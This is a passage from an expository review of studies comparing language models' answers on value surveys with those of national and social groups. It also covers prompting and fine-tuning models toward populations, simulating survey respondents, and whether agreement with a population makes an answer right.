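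For each nation, the researchers also correlated people's average answers with GPT's across all the questions. The further a country's culture was from that of the United States, on an existing measure available for 49 of the nations, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (r = −0.70). This is partly to be expected when a model's answers are closest to those of Americans, since countries that differ from the United States will tend to differ from the model too. Resemblance to GPT was even more strongly associated with national income per person and with the United Nations' Human Development Index (r = 0.85 for both).

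Atari and colleagues summarise the result with the acronym WEIRD, which psychologists use for societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They also looked for the pattern outside opinion surveys. In one task, a person sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picks the two that belong together. People in WEIRD societies more often choose by category (hair and beard), while others more often choose by relationship (hair and shampoo). GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. When asked to list ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am ...", it mostly gave personal traits, as people in WEIRD societies do, rather than family ties and social roles.

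However, GPT was also unlike every country in some respects. The researchers reduced the survey data to a smaller number of dimensions, ordered by how much of the variation each captures. GPT was near the Western countries on the first two dimensions, but was an outlier from all human populations on the third and fourth.

### Questions in other languages

Most of these results come from questions in English, and the language alone might draw out the views of English speakers. MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, reports that Atari's team got largely the same results when it repeated its analysis with newer models and with questions in Spanish.

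Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' views better. They tested three OpenAI models and three sizes of Gemma, a family of open models from Google, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They had each model imagine surveying random people on a topic and write their replies, rather than give its own answer. Another model labelled each reply as for or against. The score was the correlation across topics between the share of these invented people in favour and the share in favour in the real survey.

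Among Gemma models, greater language ability went with a closer match in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English. The relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero in Danish and Portuguese, and in Dutch the more capable models matched less closely. With only three models in each family, these trends are uncertain.

A model's self-consistency, meaning how similar its answers are when a topic comes up again, predicted how well it matched a population better than its language ability did. Noise lowers any correlation, so a model can score higher just by answering more consistently. The best scores were only about 0.4, whereas most pairs of countries in the study correlated at 0.7 to 0.95. The two figures use different kinds of correlation, but the difference is large enough to suggest that no model closely resembled any country.

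Rystrøm and colleagues also compared each model's agreement with Americans to its agreement with native speakers of the language of the questions. Five of the six models were closer to Americans in Dutch, three in Danish, and none in Portuguese. Dutch and Danish text each comes mostly from one country, so if a model's values came from the language of its training text, its answers in these languages should have been closer to those of native speakers. The American lean should also have appeared in Portuguese if the values came entirely from feedback training in English.

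In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested one model, GPT-4o-mini, in far more languages. They chose 13 actions that both the WVS and the European Values Study ask people to rate from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable". They gave the model the official wording in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by the share of interviews in each language.

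The model's answers varied considerably with the language, but this did not make them match local opinion. They were closest to people's answers in English-speaking and Western European countries and further away elsewhere. The pattern also depended on the subject:

- On cheating on taxes, taking bribes and similar offences, the model condemned the behaviour almost without exception in every language, and was stricter than people in most countries.
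- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers in all languages fell within a narrow range typical of WEIRD countries, so the largest mismatches were outside them.
- On political violence, it was generally more permissive than people, and its answers differed more between countries than theirs did.

Overall, the model's answers made WEIRD and other countries look more alike than the surveys do. This is partly because the study uses one set of model answers per language, so Spain and Mexico get nearly the same answers however much their people differ. Kenya's answers, like Britain's, come mostly from questions in English. But shared languages can't explain where the answers on homosexuality and abortion cluster.

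### Social groups within Europe

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (August 2026) combines the two approaches by comparing models with both national and social groups. It asks ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, 47 questions from the European Social Survey, each 20 times in English. It then compares each model's most common answers with each individual respondent's answers, leaving out eight questions that at least one model never answered.

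The models' average agreement was highest in Scandinavia and central Europe and lowest in some Balkan and Baltic countries. Sweden scored highest and Bulgaria lowest, with a difference of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference is larger than the gap between groups on any of the 15 social traits in the study.

Religion had the largest effect of any trait. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and religious people generally scored lower than others. Agreement also rose with education, income and interest in politics. People who felt financially comfortable scored 0.04 higher than those who were struggling most. Women scored 0.01 higher than men. Age had no consistent effect, since some models matched younger people better and others matched older people better.

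Several of the questions are about gay rights and gender equality. Models usually answered these in favour of equal rights or refused, which may explain much of the lower agreement with religious people. Most of the eight excluded questions were about controversial topics or specific institutions, so the gap might have been wider if all the models had answered them.

Differences between countries could reflect who lives there, for instance if Sweden has more graduates than Bulgaria. To check this, the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had about the same social make-up. The differences hardly changed. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the countries' average scores fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241.

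Country and social traits each explained a similar amount of the variation in how well individual people agreed with a model. Together they explained between 28% and 43%, depending on the model, so most of the variation was between people with the same country and social traits. For most models, country mattered much less on the 21 questions about personal values alone than when the questions also covered practical subjects such as climate change and trust in institutions.

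The models' overall scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large scored highest, and both tended to choose the middle of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, a 5 is never more than five points from anybody's answer, but a 10 can be ten points away. These two models may therefore have scored high because they avoided extreme answers. The researchers found that people's tendency to give extreme or moderate answers did not explain the main group differences, although it could have contributed to them for these two models.

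### What recurs across the studies

Studies using different surveys, formulas, languages and models have found that models' answers are close to those of Western countries. Durmus and colleagues compared whole answer distributions, Tao and colleagues compared ten averages, and Atari and colleagues used correlations over 262 variables. The European study found a similar gradient within Europe, and the lean towards self-expression values persisted in Nguyen and Ahmad's test of noise.

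*AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026) describes a June 2026 test in which *The Economist* put WVS questions to 25 leading models, most of which were again in the self-expression half of the map. The magazine also gave the models questions from a poll of American voters, and most leaned left when asked in English, according to excerpts in *More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026).

OpinionQA and the European study both found a poor match between models and religious people. Both also found a match with educated and wealthy people, though in OpinionQA only OpenAI's two newest models at the time matched wealthy people.

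Other findings have not been replicated consistently. People over 65 were among the worst-matched groups in OpinionQA, but in Europe the result for older people depended on the model. The country that models match most closely also varies between studies, as one would expect given the effect of a prompt's tone. Atari and colleagues found that it was the United States or Uruguay, while Tao and colleagues found that it was Finland, Sweden, Australia or the Netherlands.

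### Possible causes

The most common explanation is the training text. English makes up 46% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, according to Tunguz, and much of the other training text also comes from rich countries. Why Evolution Is True quotes *The Economist*'s results for Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Its answers rated God as extremely important, described it as very proud to be a British citizen, and put more weight on law and order than those of any of the leading models.

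The same excerpts describe a study by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who put politically charged questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more its language produced answers favourable to the regime, compared with answers in English. This can be consistent with the finding that Russian questions did not bring Anthropic's model closest to Russians, because a language can shift a model's answers without changing which country is nearest. Opinions about a government are also more exposed to censorship than opinions about divorce.

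*People Are Not Just Their Countries* found that models matched both heavy internet users and people who are rarely online better than people in between. If models simply reflected whoever writes online, they should match heavy users best and people who are rarely online worst. Atari and colleagues likewise found that a country's resemblance to GPT was less closely related to internet access (r = 0.69) than to income. These are crude tests, because people who are rarely online may share opinions with people who write a lot.

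The people who rate models' replies are a second possible influence on whose opinions a model matches. The groups that OpenAI's newer models matched best in OpinionQA resembled the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated and included almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models, so the raters may have been different people. Durmus and colleagues tested for an effect directly by varying the amount of human-feedback training, and were surprised to find that it made no strong difference to whose opinions their model matched.

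Tao and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have caused the shift towards secular values between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5-turbo. But the GPT-3 model they tested was text-davinci-002, which Santurkar and colleagues classify as already adapted with human feedback. The comparison therefore doesn't separate models trained with human feedback from models trained without it.

Developers also make choices, such as which principles to write down and which replies to discourage. On *The Economist*'s map, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 and V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the axis from traditional to secular values, while R1 was almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a company's home country evidently doesn't determine where its models fall. When asked whether very rich people usually deserve their success, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, mostly agreed, Claude partially disagreed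 and DeepSeek's model disagreed outright. If the companies all train on much the same web pages, such differences are hard to attribute to training text alone, but they could come from the raters as easily as from deliberate policy.

Finally, some of the pattern may be an artefact of measurement. Near-uniform answers may explain the base models' results, but they don't explain well the Western tendency of later models such as GPT-4o, which rated homosexuality fully justifiable every time Nguyen and Ahmad asked. Random answers also score poorly on the correlations across questions that Atari and colleagues and Vicario and colleagues used, because a random guesser's average is near the middle of the scale on every question.

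The effects of text, raters and company policy are harder to tell apart, because all three usually change together from one commercial model to the next. Separating them would require training copies of one base model on feedback from different groups of people while keeping everything else the same.

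## Prompting and training models to match a population

Whatever makes a model's default answers resemble those of Swedes or Americans, researchers can try to move them closer to those of another population by changing the prompt or training the model further on survey data.

One reason to match a model to a population is to simulate survey respondents. Fewer people now answer polls, which makes polling more expensive and less reliable, and many candidates and local governments can't afford it. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) suggests that models could fill some of the gaps at a small fraction of the cost. Another reason is to serve users from a particular place. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) starts from the expectation that a model's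 answers to subjective questions will suit the people whose language the user writes in. A third reason is to make a model's output more varied. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives the example of a model whose book reviews are overwhelmingly positive, and suggests matching its output to the spread of readers' reviews on Goodreads.

### Three kinds of pluralism

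Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for attempts to make models reflect disagreement among people instead of a single view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three such aims. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with an invented example in which 50% of people want a broad expansion of their city's car-free streets, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the current access for cars.

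- **Overton pluralism** is the aim that a model set out the range of reasonable views instead of choosing one. Its reply would describe all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of positions that people treat as acceptable in public debate.
- **Steerable pluralism** is the aim that a model answer faithfully from a perspective someone gives it. If the prompt says to put access for people with limited mobility first, the reply would explain and follow that priority.
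- **Distributional pluralism** is the aim that a model give each answer as often as a reference population does. Over 100 conversations, it would favour a broad expansion about 50 times, exemptions 30 times and the current access 20 times.

A chatbot built for Overton pluralism gives every user much the same overview of opinions, while one built for distributional pluralism may give each user a single opinion, in which case about one in five would hear only the case for keeping the cars.

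A survey agreement score tests distributional pluralism, because it compares the shares of answers. It tests steerable pluralism only when the perspective belongs to a group that pollsters have surveyed, such as Jordanians or people over 65. Pollsters have no answer distribution for a priority such as access for people with limited mobility, so someone would have to judge whether the reply follows from it. For a surveyed group, Wu and Bodhwani suggest calculating

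Δ = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

where D is a distance between answer distributions. A positive Δ means that steering brought the model closer to the group. A model's answers can change a great deal and still have a negative Δ. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ, because a model that invents differences there is amplifying stereotypes.

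The score records only which option a model picks, so it doesn't test Overton pluralism. A model could pick the three options in the right proportions but argue for only one position whenever it writes a paragraph. Wu and Bodhwani propose two other measures. Coverage is the share of the positions people support that appear in the model's reply, and validity is the share of the positions in the reply that people support. If a reply describes the broad expansion, the exemptions and a total car ban that nobody supports, its coverage and validity are both two-thirds. Listing every conceivable position would raise coverage to 1 but lower validity. Someone still has to decide which positions count as supported and whose support counts.

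Ordinary chatbots may already have some Overton pluralism, since long replies often mention several perspectives, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Few researchers have measured it. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by aim and population, counting some more than once, and found 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and only four for Overton pluralism.

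### Steering by country and language

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares four kinds of prompt for 13 pairings of a language with a country, such as Arabic with Jordan. All four put the survey question in the local language. One contained only the question, and the other three added a line meaning "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan" or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" The researchers calculated how much closer the answers to each prompt were to the survey results than the model's default answers in English, using a distance that runs from 0 to 1.

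| Model | Language only | "I am from ..." | "Answer as if ..." | "How would someone ..." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three country prompts. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 is doubtful because Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. Most of the distance remained even with the best prompts, falling from 0.343 to 0.270 for GPT-5.4. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable because each model answered each question only once per prompt.

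The gains were largest for countries whose values differ most from those of English-speaking countries. Jordan had the largest gain with three of the four models. For Britain, GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010, and Qwen's answers moved away from those of people in Britain, Canada and the United States. Similarly, Tao and colleagues found that naming the country moved GPT-4o's answers much closer to Jordan's but further from Finland's. The models apparently capture broad contrasts between countries better than fine ones. They also did best on conspicuous subjects such as the importance of God, and worst on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted much more trust than Indians reported and did not predict the high trust that people in China reported.

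Models built for one region did no better. When asked to predict the Arab countries' answers, Jais, an Arabic-oriented model with 8 billion parameters, moved away from them by 0.022 on average, while the four general models moved closer by 0.036 to 0.121. Size may explain this difference better than regional focus.

The table suggests that translating a question achieves little, which agrees with what Durmus and colleagues found in 2023. Liu and colleagues, who also wrote *Speak vs. Know*, got a better result. They had eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, state percentages for 144 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS). They chose ten countries where interviewers had used a single language, and asked the questions in English and in that language. Some prompts named no country, some told the model to pretend to be from the country, and some also gave five real answer distributions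 from there. Switching to the local language raised the OpinionQA score in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. These are the average scores for two of the countries:

| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Pretend to be from there | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Same, with five real examples | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

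Writing in Chinese without naming China helped about as much as naming China in English. The way the models answered may explain why this result differs from those of the earlier studies. A shift of a few percentage points shows up when a model states percentages, but often disappears when it has to pick one option. Because stating percentages is a form of estimation, Liu and colleagues' result is good evidence that prompting in a particular language can improve a model's estimates, but weaker evidence that a Chinese speaker who asks for advice will get an answer closer to Chinese opinion.

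### Training on survey answers

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tests whether a small amount of training works better than prompting, which leaves the model unchanged. The researchers asked models to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10, answering as 63 types of people from China, Slovakia and the United States, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. For each of two models, they picked the five types it matched worst. These were all American for Bielik-11B, a Polish model, and all Chinese for Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

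They then trained each model on its five types' most common answers to about 200 other WVS questions, leaving out everything about religion. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original model fixed and trains a small set of additional numbers. Afterwards they asked about God again. Bielik moved closer to all five American types, by 16.8% on average. Qwen moved further from four of its five Chinese types, and its average distance grew by 13.9%. With only five types, this increase could be due to chance.

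As Bielik got closer to the Americans in question, its average distance from the Chinese types rose by 50%, while its distance from the Slovak types fell by 10%. Its five worst matches were all American before training and all Chinese afterwards. The average answer to the question is 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China, so a shift towards higher numbers for everybody would produce this pattern. The researchers take Bielik's improvement on an unseen subject as a sign that it learned something about the culture of those Americans, but it may only have learned to give higher numbers. One test question isn't enough to tell which.

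Jo tested generalization more broadly, with a very small model, Llama-3.2 1B, and about 1,500 questions from OpinionQA. The training target was the whole answer distribution instead of the most common answer. For each question x and answer letter v, let P(v|x) be the share of people who chose the letter and Q(v|x) the model's probability. Training minimized the cross-entropy

L = −Σ P(v|x) log Q(v|x)

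summed over all questions and letters. This is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the people's shares. Jo trained on 70% of the questions and kept 15% for the final test. The average Wasserstein distance from people's answers was 0.22 before training. Afterwards it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the unseen ones.

Much of that gain is possible without any information about the questions. Jo also tested the untrained model, adjusting only its temperature, which controls how spread out its answers are, and using one setting for every question. This cut the distance from 0.22 to 0.17, so more than half of the improvement on unseen questions could have come from getting the general spread right. The split was also random, so the training set could have included questions closely related to an unseen one from the same poll.

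To make the test harder, Jo trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion or the environment, and tested it on the others. The model improved on all but one of the pairings. The largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on politics or Covid-19, and Jo concludes that success depends on how closely the topics are related. But training on any topic may simply teach the model how spread out poll answers usually are, which would also explain why nearly every pairing showed improvement.

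Training had side effects that were hard to predict. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model trained on OpinionQA did worse in almost all of 15 randomly chosen subjects. Jo suspects that training it to spread probability over the answer letters hurt its performance on questions with one right answer. A second copy, which Jo trained on free-text answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on the knowledge test but became worse at creative writing. It left about one story in three unfinished and wrote jokes without punchlines.

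Jo also asked the OpinionQA-trained model eight ordinary questions, including what it thought of the death penalty and of universal healthcare, and collected 100 replies to each. The replies showed no discernible difference from the untrained model's, even though training had nearly halved the model's distance from American opinion on multiple-choice questions. This result comes from one small model and an informal reading of its replies.

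### Flattening and stereotypes

A model can also get closer to each population while its answers for different populations become more alike. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on the answers of 20 WVS respondents from each of 14 countries. They gave the models personas that included country, age, sex, education and social class, and compared the models' answers with those of respondents outside the training data. On ordered scales, a model's answer earned partial credit for being close to the respondent's. They used the same scoring method to measure diversity, meaning how much a model's answers differ between personas from different countries.

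Training raised every model's agreement, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100, but sharply reduced diversity. Real people from different countries scored 37.9 on diversity, while the models scored 17.5 to 31.2 before training and no higher than 11 afterwards. In the most extreme case, a version of Gemma-2 that Zhang and colleagues had trained without American or Australian data gained 2.2 points of agreement while its diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5. It gave nearly the same answer whichever country its persona came from. People used an average of 3.6 different options per question, and the trained models used between 1.1 and 1.7.

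The human figure is hard to match because it includes individual differences that no list of seven or so characteristics could predict. But that difficulty doesn't explain the collapse, because the models started closer to the human figure and moved away from it.

The shared answer was often the majority's. People gave the most common answer 50% of the time, and most of the trained models gave it more often, up to 58%. But sometimes the shared answer differed from the majority's. On a question about trust in people of another nationality, 54% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", while nearly all the trained models always chose "do not trust very much". Zhang and colleagues describe this as a retreat to a safe option near most people's answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because an option chosen by more than half of respondents gets the highest average credit under their measure.

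Such a fixed response becomes a stereotype when a model applies it to people it doesn't fit. When asked about attendance at religious services, one trained version of Qwen3 mostly gave an answer that only 6% of people had chosen. For one Nigerian persona, agreement fell after training in all the model families, dropping from 51.5 to 37.6 in one Qwen model. Prompts can produce stereotypes too. Durmus and colleagues found them in the reasons their model gave when answering as a Russian, and Chae and colleagues found that prompts naming only a country exaggerated national differences. Training on several countries at once can have the opposite effect and make a model's answers for them nearly identical.

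Zhang and colleagues suggest that training concentrates cultural information in a narrow part of the network. In most of their tests, fewer than 10% of the units that responded most strongly to the survey questions before training still did so afterwards. They present this idea as an interpretation, not as proof of the cause.

### Simulating survey respondents

Agreement with real respondents is the right test for a model meant to stand in for a survey, whether or not the respondents' answers are correct. *Out of One, Many* introduced the term "silicon sampling" for using a model to generate a virtual population of respondents, and called a model's ability to reproduce the attitudes of many different groups "algorithmic fidelity". *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes one of that paper's tests, in which GPT-3 was given a real person's answers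 to a 2016 American election survey, with one answer missing, and had to predict the missing answer. Its predictions agreed relatively well with the real answers.

Later results were less encouraging. According to *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026), Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated averages could be close to those of real surveys, but the answers varied too little and had the wrong relationships to people's characteristics. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* found a similar problem in the links between answers to different questions.

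Asking a model for percentages instead of simulating individual answers fixes part of this problem. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini predict how 20 groups of Americans, defined by ideology, gender and race, answered 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 people. In one condition the model answered each question 20 times as a member of the group, and in the other it estimated the group's answer distribution directly. The direct estimates were closer to the real distribution in 77% of 1,680 comparisons. The simulated individuals often gave 20 identical answers, which helped only when the real group was almost unanimous.

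The errors of the direct estimates were also fairly predictable. A statistical model given a question's wording and the group it concerned could account for about half of the variation in error on questions it hadn't seen. Errors tended to be larger for conservatives, for example. The same approach could not predict errors for the simulated individuals. A pollster could therefore use direct estimates where they are likely to be accurate and pay for human respondents elsewhere. However, the survey data came out in March 2023 and GPT-4o-mini's training data run to October 2023, so the training data may include summaries of the results.

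Market researchers report success at a different task, ranking products. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method, developed with Colgate-Palmolive, that lets the model answer in its own words and converts each answer into a rating. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, the method reproduced people's ranking of the products about 90% as reliably as people reproduce their own when asked again. But such a ranking requires only an overall rating for each product, while social scientists more often want to know who holds which view.

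Da Silva and colleagues tested that with four WVS questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. They divided respondents from five countries into as many as 687 groups by characteristics such as age, education and employment, and compared each group with a model's answers for it. They calculated three scores:

- Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a group's real and simulated answers.
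- Adaptability compares the amount of difference between groups. If A is the typical distance between two simulated groups divided by the typical distance between two real ones, the score is A or 1/A, whichever is smaller.
- Structure is the rank correlation between the real and simulated distances for all pairs of groups, with negative values set to 0. It is high if the groups that resemble each other in the survey also do so in the simulation.

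The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three measures, so it is 0 if any of them is 0. A simulation could score perfectly on adaptability but poorly on structure if it made young and old people differ exactly as much as real groups do, when the real division is between graduates and non-graduates.

The study covered six open models with up to 31 billion parameters, further-trained versions of them, the older model Mixtral and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Over 164 combinations of model, question and elicitation method, median accuracy was 0.83, but the median structure correlation was only 0.06. Predicting the average of all the groups' answers for every group, which requires no knowledge of how the groups differ, was at least as accurate in 157 of the 164. Predicting larger differences between groups did not help much. Nine combinations using the original open models and GPT-5.6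 Terra exaggerated the differences, and only one of these had a structure correlation above 0.1.

Sampling error probably makes the structure scores look somewhat worse than they should. The 687 groups are spread over three waves in five countries, so a national sample of 1,500 would leave about 33 people in each group, and distances between such small groups are partly due to chance. Even so, a correlation of 0.06 gives little reason to trust these models to show which groups think alike.

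Da Silva and colleagues also trained the six open models towards Germany and Mexico with an existing method called CultureLLM, which uses one typical answer per country for each training question. The overall score fell slightly on average for both countries. Training towards Mexico brought the average answer for Mexico closer to the real one by 0.038, but it also reduced the differences between groups of Mexicans. The choice of training target may matter. The researchers also trained one small model on whole answer distributions, and it kept more of the differences between groups, and more of their real pattern, than it did with CultureLLM's method, although the training data also differed in other ways.

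## Whether agreement with a population shows that an answer is right

A model that simulates survey respondents should match them, because its purpose is to predict their answers. When a chatbot answers a user's question about abortion or immigration, matching a population counts in its favour only if there is a reason for it to answer as that population does. Some studies assume there is such a reason, while others don't claim there is.

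### What the studies claim for their scores

Santurkar and colleagues write that subjective questions, unlike ordinary test questions, have no correct answers to steer a model towards. They add that steering could help personalise a model but could also create echo chambers. Like Durmus and colleagues, they measure how far models agree with populations but do not say that models should agree with them.

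In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that an evaluation should reveal a model's values instead of prescribing them. Johnson built a benchmark for this purpose from World Values Survey data during an internship at Google. On whether respondents would object to having homosexuals as neighbours, an early Google model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. Google can't decide from this result alone whether to change the model. Someone who wants it to answer more like the Dutch presumably thinks the Dutch answer is better.

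Even these descriptive studies use words that suggest a fault. Santurkar and colleagues call newer models with lower scores "worse", and Durmus and colleagues speak of "biases". Developers may also try to raise a published score, whatever the researchers intended. Johnson recognises this by using "What we measure, we amplify" as one of the thesis's epigraphs.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* calls the distance between a model's answers and people's answers "bias", and trains models to reduce it. The paper warns that misrepresenting a group's opinions could lead to discrimination, for example when companies use models in hiring. This language is partly justified, because the researchers told each model to answer as a particular kind of person. If a model greatly overstates how important God is to young Chinese men, it has made a factual mistake about them, and a survey is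 the right way to find that mistake. But an answer the model gives by default, without being told whom to answer as, doesn't describe anyone in particular, so a difference from the survey results isn't a mistake in the same sense.

Liu and colleagues add a second goal to the expectation that a model will suit the speakers of a user's language. Because no model can match every country at once, they hypothesise that the ideal is the average distribution of human opinion. They measure how closely this average matches each country and compare the model's match with that figure. They say that a model "over-aligns" with a country if it is closer to that country than the average is, and "under-aligns" if it is further away. By this standard, DeepSeek-R1 is about right for the United States, too close to some developed countries and too far from most others.

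A model can't match both local opinion and the world's average opinion when the two differ. If it answers Arabic speakers as Jordanians would, for example, it isn't giving them the world average. The difficulty of matching everyone is a reason to look for a compromise, but it doesn't show that the average is a good one.

### From what people answer to what a model ought to answer

Durmus and colleagues asked Anthropic's model, in Turkish, about statements that call for violent protests. Should people be able to make them publicly, or should the government be able to prevent this in some circumstances? The model sided with free speech. It argued that freedom of expression is a basic right and that a government could use such limits to silence its opponents. Among Turkish respondents, 57% took the other side. Someone might reason from this as follows:

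1. Most people in Turkey think that the government should be able to prevent such statements.
2. The model, asked in Turkish, thinks that it should not.
3. Therefore the model ought to change its answer.

Durmus and colleagues report the mismatch but don't draw this conclusion. The first two lines describe what people and a model answered, while the third is about what a model ought to do. As Hume pointed out, no set of purely factual statements implies an "ought". The argument needs a further premise, such as "a model ought to answer as most people in the user's country do". Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, calls this a normative bridge premise and stresses that more facts can't supply it. For example, a survey of every adult in Turkey would make the first line more certain, but the argument would still lack that premise.

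In their 2018 paper on mimetic and anchored alignment, Kim and colleagues discuss the same gap under the name "naturalistic fallacy", a term the philosopher G. E. Moore coined in 1903. On their modest definition, no valid argument leads from premises that aren't normative to a conclusion that is relevantly normative. The word "relevantly" excludes conclusions that contain an ethical claim the premises don't support. For example, "few people tell the truth" logically implies "either not everyone is truthful, or deception is ethical", but it gives no support to the claim that deception is ethical.

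Kim and colleagues then consider the premise that machines ought to have our values, which would make the argument valid. They reject it because most people cheat a little, and machines that copied this would do harm. They also argue that the premise is self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in others. The point about cheating applies more to imitating behaviour than to imitating survey answers, since someone who cheats on taxes may well tell an interviewer that this is never justifiable. But surveys also record prejudices, which machines could copy.

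Even if a developer leaves out a population's bad values, agreement with the rest doesn't show that an answer is right, as Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) explain in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*. Their example is the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and which has collected over 30 million responses. Its designers left race and ethnicity out of the scenarios. The results therefore don't accurately describe cultures in which racial prejudice is common, and nobody has examined whether the remaining preferences are ethical. A developer who tuned a model to a survey but dropped the questions with racist majority answers would be in the same position. The developer would be using their own moral judgement to decide which questions to drop, and it's unclear why they shouldn't also apply it to the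 rest.

Four premises are more plausible than the very broad one that machines ought to have our values: that a culture's view makes a judgement right for that culture, that a large number of people are likely to be right, that matching a population is fair, and that agreement is the only available standard because the questions have no correct answers.

### Relativism

Moral relativists hold that a judgement is right or wrong only relative to a culture or some other framework. In the simplest version, if Jordanian culture approves of giving citizens priority for jobs, doing so is right in Jordan, and a model that tells a Jordanian otherwise is mistaken.

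Relativism has some appeal because people raised in different societies reach different moral conclusions with equal confidence, and nobody has found a neutral method that settles all their disputes. It is plainly correct about some customs. Whether it is rude to eat before the host does, for example, depends on where the dinner takes place. Gabriel argues that even if relativism is false, it may be prudent to align a model with a community's moral beliefs, because shared beliefs help people cooperate and keep their relationships stable.

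If a culture's approval makes a practice right, as the simple version of relativism holds, then the delegates who voted in 1838 against taking the vote from black men in Pennsylvania were wrong by definition, and so is every reformer who begins in a minority. Gabriel rejects naive relativism because oppressive practices can have wide support within a society, and argues that designers may have to build in constraints against them. A relativist can reply that a culture also has deeper principles, such as equality, by which its members can criticise its practices. That is a better theory, but applying it requires working out what the principles imply, and counting current opinions won't do this.

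Even the simple version, in which a culture's view settles which answer is right, gives no reason for a model to match the share of people who chose each answer. In Jordan, 93% of respondents agreed with the jobs statement and 3.5% disagreed, so on this view "agree" is always the right answer there. A model that disagreed in 3.5% of its replies would match the survey better than one that always agreed, but the replies that disagreed would be wrong.

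In Germany, 27% agreed and 54% disagreed, so it is less clear that Germans share a single view. A relativist might say that the question has no answer for Germany as a whole, or that the answer depends on the subculture. Neither position is a reason to pick an answer at random in proportion to how many people hold it.

Some people hold instead that a moral judgement is right relative to each individual. On this view, a model should agree with whichever user it is talking to. It should tell a Jordanian who opposes priority for citizens that his view is right, and tell a neighbour who favours it the same. National percentages would matter only for guessing a user's opinion before the user states it.

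### Whether large numbers make an answer more reliable

A different defence treats the population as a source of evidence. The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that, under certain conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than any of its members. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that n people (an odd number) answer independently, each with the same probability p of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

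P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If p is 60%, a majority of three people is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 people about 98% of the time. With 1,201 people, roughly the size of a national WVS sample, even a p of 55% makes the majority right more than 99.9% of the time.

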